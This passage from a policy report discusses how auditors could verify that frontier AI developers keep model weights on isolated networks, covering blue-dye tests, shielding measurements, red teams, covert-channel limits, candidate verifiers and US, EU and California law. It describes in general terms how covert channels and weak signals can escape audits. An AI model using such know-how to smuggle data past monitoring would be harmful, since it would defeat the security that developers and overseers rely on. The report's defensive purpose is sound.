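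If the outside computer receives a message, the isolation has failed. The developer doesn't need to work out in advance which cable or setting might be at fault. Because the software keeps trying to send messages, it can catch a connection that lasts only a few minutes, perhaps while an engineer is repairing something. This makes it well suited to detecting the accidental connections that RAND's expert described on classified networks.

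If the outside computer receives nothing, the network may still be connected to the outside. The software may have crashed, or a firewall may have blocked it on a network with an outside cable. An attacker who knew how to get past the firewall could still use that cable. The software also tries only the routes it was programmed to try. Because the outside computer is waiting for network traffic, the test won't detect a radio signal to a listener in the car park or a drive in someone's pocket.

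RAND therefore adds a manual test, in which a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for inventive ways to get information out. The team can try physical routes as well as network ones, and the developer has to close any route the team finds.

Standards differ on how often to run such tests. NIST's control SC-7(10) lets each organisation choose the interval, and the Thiergart draft doesn't specify one. Neither does FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for ordinary cloud services, according to Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*. Under SC-7(10) alone, a developer could choose to test once every ten years and still comply.

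A UK rule for defence suppliers, reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires them to test both authorised and covert channels at least every 12 months. By comparison, NIST's SC-31 makes testing covert channels optional. But the UK rule applies only at "the network boundaries", so a supplier might reasonably leave out sound or radio.

### Hiring attackers

A red team is a group of experts that the developer pays to attack its defenses. Starting at SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and with employee credentials so that it can imitate an insider. At SL4, the team should also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and the developer should use red teams to test its physical security too.

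Red teams can find combinations of weaknesses that a checklist would miss. A door, a maintenance contract and a forgotten management network might each look acceptable to a different inspector, but together give an attacker a way in. They can also find out whether guards really search bags, as long as the guards don't know about the exercise.

If the testing team fails to get in, the auditor learns only that this team couldn't do it with the time and money it had. At SL3, where RAND's attacker has up to ten people and several months, an exercise can come close to the real threat. At SL5, the attacker may have 1,000 people and several years. A team of 20 working for three months puts in five person-years, while 1,000 people working for two years put in 2,000. The real attacker may also have secret methods that no commercial team knows.

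RAND partly makes up for this by testing each independent layer of security separately, and it treats the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. A team testing the shielding, for example, can start with a transmitter already inside instead of having to smuggle one past the guards. The team can therefore test the last line of defence even if it isn't good enough to reach it unaided. SL5 has eight layers, so it would need at least eight separate tests.

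A thorough exercise creates a risk because the team learns how the defences work and writes a report listing the weak points. The developer has to protect that report about as carefully as the system it describes.

### Why passing every test doesn't prove isolation

Each test covers particular signals, devices or routes. An auditor could prove that no covert channel exists only by ruling out every possible sender, every path through the building and every place where someone could listen. No finite set of measurements can do that, and researchers are still finding new channels.

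An auditor can also miss a signal on a route that they do measure. MIRI calculates that a signal less than a millionth as strong as the background noise could in theory carry 1,000 bits per second over a 1 GHz band. The auditor's instrument might show only noise. A finding of "no signal detected" is therefore useful only if the auditor also states the weakest signal that the instrument would have detected.

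Showing that leakage stays below a limit is more realistic than showing that there is none. MIRI took this approach because it expects limiting the capacity of covert channels to be far cheaper than preventing all leakage. If the limit is a few kilobits per second, an auditor may not need to test some very slow channels, such as heat. The auditor would still have to make assumptions about how powerful a hidden sender could be and how close a listener could get. A limit loose enough to verify might also protect model weights but not cryptographic keys, which are much smaller.

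### Changes after the audit

An audit describes a facility on the day of the inspection. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly. If staff replaced one part an hour, they would install 8,760 parts between annual audits, and the previous audit would have inspected none of them.

Repairs and upgrades can also damage a shield. The NAVSEA test exists because engineers had modified an enclosure to take fibre-optic cable. Testers check whether more signal gets through than before, which would mean the new opening had weakened the shielding. A standard could require a similar measurement after every change to a shielded wall or rack, as well as at fixed intervals.

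Tamper-evident seals can help between visits. MIRI suggests setting the inspectors' own devices in clear resin full of reflective particles. The particles form a pattern that is hard to reproduce, so inspectors can compare it with their records to see whether someone has opened the device. The seal won't help if someone tampered with the device during manufacture.

Continuous monitoring could catch changes sooner. Guo and Tomlinson argue that traditional audits, which they call "point-in-time snapshots", don't suit AI systems that change constantly. They want automated, real-time logging wherever data moves. Their main concern is tracing what happens to training data, but the argument also applies to an air gap. Sensors could watch for unexpected radio signals, meters could count outgoing data, and blue-dye software could test the network continuously.

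However, Guo and Tomlinson warn that the size and speed of AI data centres make real-time monitoring very difficult. A system that treats every failed part as a possible attack may produce so many alarms that staff stop investigating them. An attacker who controls the network might also alter its logs. To prevent this, RAND's SL4 measures include sending the logs over a one-way link to a separate network, where nobody can edit them.

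Even a prompt alarm will probably come too late to stop a key from leaking, though the developer can replace the key before the thief obtains the encrypted weights.

A live feed from the protected network to an outside auditor's office would be an external connection, which the SL5 draft prohibits. Auditors could instead read the records inside the facility or take summaries out on approved media. Both options are slower, but neither opens a permanent path out of the network.

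### Matching tests to requirements

The table matches the tests to the four ways of writing an air-gap requirement.

| Form of requirement | Suitable tests | Directly measurable | Needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the facility is built | Shielding measurements; inspection of walls, doors and filters | Attenuation at stated frequencies and places; whether the building matches the plans | Whether the shielding is strong enough; whether the rules cover every physical route |
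| Total data allowed out | Overloading each link; checking counters and media records | Maximum rate of each declared connection | Effective size of the weights; years of protection needed; whether undeclared routes exist |
| Covert channels and their capacity | Measuring known channels; expert searches for new ones | Rate of a known channel under stated conditions | Power of a hidden sender; position of a listener; capacity of undiscovered channels |
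| Connections, removable media and people | Blue-dye testing; sweeps; random hardware inspections; red teams | Whether a test message gets out; whether ports work; which banned devices inspectors find | Loyalty of staff; whether they follow the rules when nobody is testing; what inspectors missed |

Auditors can measure shielding and output caps most clearly, and both work well for protecting weights. Protecting keys requires a very low limit on covert capacity, which is much harder to verify. Drafters may favor requirements that are easy to measure, and a developer could then pass every test while leaving its keys exposed.

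A standard can reduce the auditor's discretion by settling some of these judgements in advance. It could state how powerful a sender the shielding must withstand, how many servers to inspect, what share of planted devices inspectors must find, and the longest time allowed between tests. For example, if 1 per cent of servers contain a planted device and inspectors detect nine out of ten such devices in the servers they check, they would need to check 332 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

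Without such figures, two audits of the same requirement can differ greatly. NIST's guide to assessing how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information lets the customer decide how deep an assessment goes and how much it covers. This flexibility makes sense for a guide that many kinds of organisation use. But if AI developers could set the depth of their own audits, one might pass after a review of its paperwork and another after months of attempted break-ins.

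## Who could verify an AI developer's isolation

An audit needs someone to run the tests and someone to decide whether the results are good enough. Under the SL5 Standard, both can work for the developer. Thiergart and colleagues let the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit its own facility, whereas a US government official would accredit a SCIF. *Open Questions*, a web version of the draft's list of unresolved issues, asks whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation".

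No existing body has everything it would need to verify an AI developer's isolation. A verifier needs the competence to find a leak, and to judge emanations it may also need access to limits and threat assessments that governments classify. It should be independent, so that it loses nothing if the developer fails the inspection. It also needs some power to enter the building and attach consequences to a failure.

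### The developer itself

A developer's own security staff know where the cables run and are on site when someone moves one. They can test every day instead of once a year, and no outsider has to learn how the defences work.

The SL5 draft also complicates outside visits. Anyone without the highest of its five vetting levels needs a continuous escort who has it, and the developer must log everything the visitor does. An outside auditor without that clearance would have to be escorted by the people whose work they are there to check.

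The main objection is the conflict of interest. A chief security officer who refuses to accredit a new data centre could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle while competitors train their next models. Under the US rules for SCIFs, the site security manager oversees security during construction and reports any departure from the requirements to the accrediting official. The SL5 draft lets the site security manager also be the accrediting official, and so approve their own work.

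Even an honest company may set its security standards too low. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 policy proposal, that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't.

Penalties for false statements could make self-certification more credible, but the Pentagon's experience isn't encouraging. For years it let contractors certify for themselves that they were protecting sensitive unclassified information. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls. The government can use the False Claims Act to sue contractors that lie about their security, and has won settlements worth millions of dollars. But that law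 covers claims for government money, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that sells only to private customers.

### SCIF accreditors and TEMPEST authorities

Government officials accredit SCIFs, and for most military sites they come from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The CTTA who advises on shielding must also be a government employee. These specialists can see the classified emission limits and the threat information for a particular location, which private auditors normally can't. The accrediting officials can also refuse accreditation, in which case the room can't hold the classified information it was built for.

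The authority of the officials who accredit SCIFs comes from the classified information inside, however. A company can normally get a SCIF only if a government agency sponsors it, usually because of a classified contract. The weights of a privately funded commercial model are not ordinarily classified, so no accrediting official has a duty to inspect the building that holds them or a right to enter it.

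There are a few ways around this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information-sharing or new legal authority as ways to get government help with vetting staff, and the same methods could be used to bring in accreditors. The task force also plans to map its standard to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information. A developer that hosts secret work for the military already needs government approval for that environment. It could build its own most sensitive cluster to the same design, although the approval wouldn't automatically cover that cluster.

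These officials also mostly know offices and conference rooms, and may never have assessed an AI data hall. Government approval doesn't prove security, because, as IAPS points out, foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

The government is not neutral either. The agency that accredits a data centre may belong to a department that wants to use the model inside. The agency would have good reason to keep spies out, but also a reason to get the centre running on time.

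### Private assessors

The US government can't inspect every supplier itself, so it relies heavily on private assessors. In FedRAMP, its approval scheme for cloud services, a cloud company usually hires an accredited assessor to test its security controls, and government officials use the results to decide whether agencies may use the service.

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of its problems with contractors' self-assessments. It has three levels:

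| CMMC level | Information the contractor handles | Who assesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | The contractor or a private assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The same, where state hackers are a particular concern | A Pentagon assessment team, every three years |

Such schemes have the advantage of already operating at scale. Assessors follow a published method, so different assessors should reach similar conclusions, and careless assessment firms can lose their accreditation. CMMC also bars assessors from certifying clients they have advised on compliance.

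Assessors could do much of an air-gap audit, such as checking entry logs, media records, disabled ports and the capacity of each declared link, but they need a finished standard to assess against. IAPS argued that a standard for AI data centres would let companies credibly signal their security to investors, insurers and customers. However, an assessor can't certify a company against the SL5 draft while its output cap has no figure.

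The usual objection is that the client pays the assessor, so an assessor with a reputation for failing clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor. Competence is also a problem at the highest levels, where the attackers are intelligence services and some of the limits are secret. The Pentagon seems to have accepted this, since its own staff do the level 3 assessments.

In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed outside audits, to issue more than 500 fraudulent certificates. The security company Fox-IT investigated and reported strong signs that the signing servers were reachable from DigiNotar's management network, even though they stood in a TEMPEST-proof room. An inspector who looked only at the room would have missed such a connection.

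Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Certificate authorities also pay their own auditors, but browser makers read the results and can effectively put an authority out of business. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent, though cloud providers, insurers or government customers could fill that role if they made an independent audit a condition of doing business.

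AI developers are about to start hiring auditors of some kind. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors could therefore start a month before the standards they would audit against exist, and there is no deadline for them to finish.

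It isn't clear that the auditors will check isolation. The controls are supposed to monitor "key areas", but the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in December that those areas had not been fully defined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from an accreditation requirement. The question still matters because a company that can choose any auditor can choose a lenient one.

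### Public AI institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Both employ people who understand how developers train and run models, knowledge that SCIF accreditors generally lack, and neither depends on developers for income. As government bodies, they could also ask for help from agencies that know the classified limits. CAISI could ask the NSA, and AISI could ask the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's national authority on TEMPEST.

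However, a team that is good at finding out whether a model can help design a weapon may not know how to test a shielded door. Both institutes also work mainly through agreements with developers and have no general legal right to enter a data centre. An institute that needs a developer's cooperation to see its next model may be reluctant to embarrass it by reporting flaws in its isolation.

A joint team would fix the skills problem. An institute could lead the audit and decide what matters for an AI system, and borrowed specialists could measure the emanations. Without legislation, the lack of legal power is harder to fix than the lack of skills.

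### Nevo's testbeds and live-fire exercises

Nevo's 2025 proposal gives government agencies a much larger role. Either CAISI or CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, would maintain testbeds where specialists could try to break into AI hardware and look for side channels. Proprietary designs make AI chips hard for independent researchers to study, a problem that IAPS identified and that the testbeds would help with. A single test of a chip could serve every developer that buys it, and a private assessor could rely on the result without repeating the test.

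Nevo also wants the government to run quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and some would start with an insider's credentials. Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly.

These exercises would address the main weakness of commercial red teams, which is that they can't imitate an intelligence service's secret methods. A facility that withstood four such exercises over a year would have much better evidence of its security than one that had only completed a checklist.

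An intelligence agency might hold back its best methods in an exercise without the developer knowing, because using a secret software flaw risks revealing it. US law bars the CIA from internal security functions, so its role in test break-ins at American companies would need careful legal limits. Developers might also object to exercises that could give intelligence agencies access to their customers' data.

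An exercise could avoid some of this by using a facility that holds dummy weights and no customer data. Nevo recommends starting with small prototype data centres, funded or run by the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy. The prototypes would run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through partnerships with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

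Government ownership would largely solve the problem of access, because the government wouldn't need permission to inspect its own building. But the government would then be checking itself.

### Independent AI auditors and the METR precedent

The closest precedent for deep outside access to a frontier developer is METR's work at Anthropic in 2026, although it did not concern buildings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that the work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

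That comes to roughly 1,100 hours of work. Inspecting a random sample of 299 servers, at 15 minutes each, would take about 75 hours. An organisation of METR's size could therefore do a useful part of an air-gap audit if it hired people with the right skills.

Under the terms of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR had the right to disclose any removal and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

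METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can at least see roughly what was left out, although METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

An auditor working on these terms can still disagree in public. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised, among other things, the small sample in a staff survey. In November, after seeing a private version of a later report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's practice of giving METR private versions goes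 back at least to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

Anthropic invited METR in and could decline to do so again. Interviews and internal data are useful when a company wants an honest answer, but a company with something to hide could choose what to show. An air-gap auditor can bring its own instruments, so it doesn't have to rely on what staff tell it. A security audit would probably lead to heavier redactions, though, because details of a security weakness could help a thief, whereas details of Anthropic's research could help its competitors.

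Like any private body, METR would also have to let government specialists judge whether a wall meets a classified limit.

### Inspectors under an international agreement

No international agreement on AI provides for inspections of data centres. If states ever agree to such inspections, the inspectors might resemble those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check nuclear material in countries that have accepted the agency's safeguards. Such inspectors would be independent of the developer and its government, and the agreement could oblige governments to let them in. The MIRI study's defences against hidden channels are designed for this kind of verifier.

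Treaty inspectors would be looking for secret training runs, so they might accept a leak fast enough to carry away a developer's keys. Developers would also worry that some inspectors were spies. An inspector from a rival state would see the defences from the inside, and inspection equipment might also contain a transmitter.

Nuclear inspections offer some partial ways to protect sensitive information. A state can object to individual inspectors, and under some agreements it can cover sensitive equipment before they enter. For warhead inspections, British and Norwegian scientists built a device that measured radiation from a sealed container and showed only a green or red light. Neither side had to reveal the measurement, but both had to trust the device. A shielding meter could work in a similar way, but it is harder to imagine a device that could confirm the absence of a hidden transmitter.

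The table compares the candidates as they stand in December 2026.

| Verifier | Competence | Access to classified limits | Independence from the developer | Power to compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Knows its own systems; may lack emanations specialists | Only with a government partner | None | Over its own staff |
| SCIF accreditors and CTTAs | Strong on rooms and emanations; little experience of AI halls | Yes | Good, though the government may be a customer | Can refuse accreditation, but only where classified work is involved |
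| FedRAMP and CMMC assessors | Strong on records and network controls; weaker on emanations | Not normally | Limited, because the developer pays | None directly; the government can withhold contracts |
| CAISI and the UK AISI | Strong on models; would need to borrow building specialists | Possible through other agencies | Good, but they rely on voluntary access | Little at present |
| Independent AI auditors | Strong on models and company data | No | Good if unpaid, but access is by invitation | None |
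| Treaty inspectors | Not yet in existence | Unlikely | Potentially the best | Whatever the treaty grants |

The possible verifiers have different strengths, so it would make sense to divide the work among them. A CTTA could judge the shielding, a private assessor could check media records, and an intelligence agency's red team could try to break in. Someone would still have to be responsible for the whole boundary.

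### What the law requires

Present law obliges some developers to protect their models, but seldom specifies how or gives anyone the job of checking the building.

The EU comes closest to having a regulator that could verify a developer's isolation. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers. However, these powers don't establish routine inspections of the physical infrastructure, such as walls and cables.

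Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice define a "security goal" naming the attackers they intend to withstand, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The code lists outside security reviews and red-teaming among the ways to check a company's security. But a company can meet its goal without an air gap, and the code doesn't require SL5.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about following it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework says it keeps weights on an isolated network, that claim therefore has some legal force.

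SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, developers must explain how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but they can apparently comply by saying they make little use of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

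The US defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must address insider threats, tampering and theft, and may build on existing schemes such as CMMC. It could eventually bring assessors into AI data centres, but only those of companies that want defence work. A related provision directs the NSA to prepare a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft, which nobody has to follow.

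Incident reporting is also patchy. IAPS notes that most AI companies didn't have to report security breaches when it wrote, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant one in 2023 after judging that the attacker was acting alone. Without such reports, outsiders can't check whether a company that passed an audit was later breached.

Congress has three serious proposals before it, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

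| Bill | Who would verify | What developers would face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators based inside AI companies | Government safety standards for models, tested before internal or public use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before any release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

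The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor. Its backers published an outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version already included independent audits and also set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones. Hashim and colleagues say the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

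For isolation, the most important difference is whether testing is required before internal use or only before public release. The SL5 Standard is mainly for models that a company keeps to itself. A rule that applies only at release might never cover those models, but the SAFE AI Act would. Its resident evaluators would also be well placed to notice a new cable or an unexplained visitor, if Congress or the regulator made that part of their job. All three bills are mainly about how models behave, and evaluators hired to test models might not be able to inspect shielding.

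The SAFE AI Act would also be slow, since most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028, about when the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to its standard. By then, developers would already have made the basic construction decisions for their facilities.

Until legislation passes, the accord is the main federal arrangement for outside checks on frontier developers. Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

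### How much to publish

Suppose an auditor measures a data hall and finds that it meets the standard everywhere except beside the eastern cable entrance. Publishing that finding would show spies where the isolation is weak. If the auditor publishes only "failed", the public can't judge how serious the problem is. Publishing only "passed" is no better, because it doesn't show how thorough the audit was.

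Much of the useful information is less sensitive than the location of a weak point. An auditor could safely publish most of the following:

- the version of the standard and the boundary it was applied to;
- the lowest attenuation measured at each frequency, without the place;
- the output cap, and the effective size of the weights it assumes;
- the number of servers inspected, and the share of planted devices that inspectors found;
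- the size of the red team, its starting access and the time it had;
- who paid, and what the developer removed from the report.

With these figures, outsiders could calculate how long a theft would take at the permitted rate, or how likely the sample was to miss a single bad server. The figures could also help an attacker, since a spy who knew that a wall achieves 60 dB instead of 100 might decide that listening is worth the trouble. A developer with poor results would have the strongest security argument for hiding them, which is a reason not to let the developer decide whether to publish.

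SB 53 sensibly lets developers remove material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. METR's terms with Anthropic go further by letting the auditor tell readers whether its conclusions depend on the removed material.

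A second, complete report could go to a government body whose staff have security clearances. That body could check whether the public summary was fair and whether the developer had fixed the problems. But the body would be an attractive target, because its files would describe the weak points of every leading AI company.

An auditor could also delay publishing a flaw until the developer has had time to fix it. Security researchers often give software makers about 90 days, and an auditor could do the same for a badly configured gateway or an unlocked electrical room. But a flaw in a shielded building might take a year to repair. Delaying the report that long would leave customers and the public relying on a pass from the previous audit, and attackers might infer a flaw from the missing annual report. When a repair would take that long, someone needs the authority to make the developer move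 its weights or stop using the facility until the work is finished. US law currently gives no verifier that authority over a purely commercial site.
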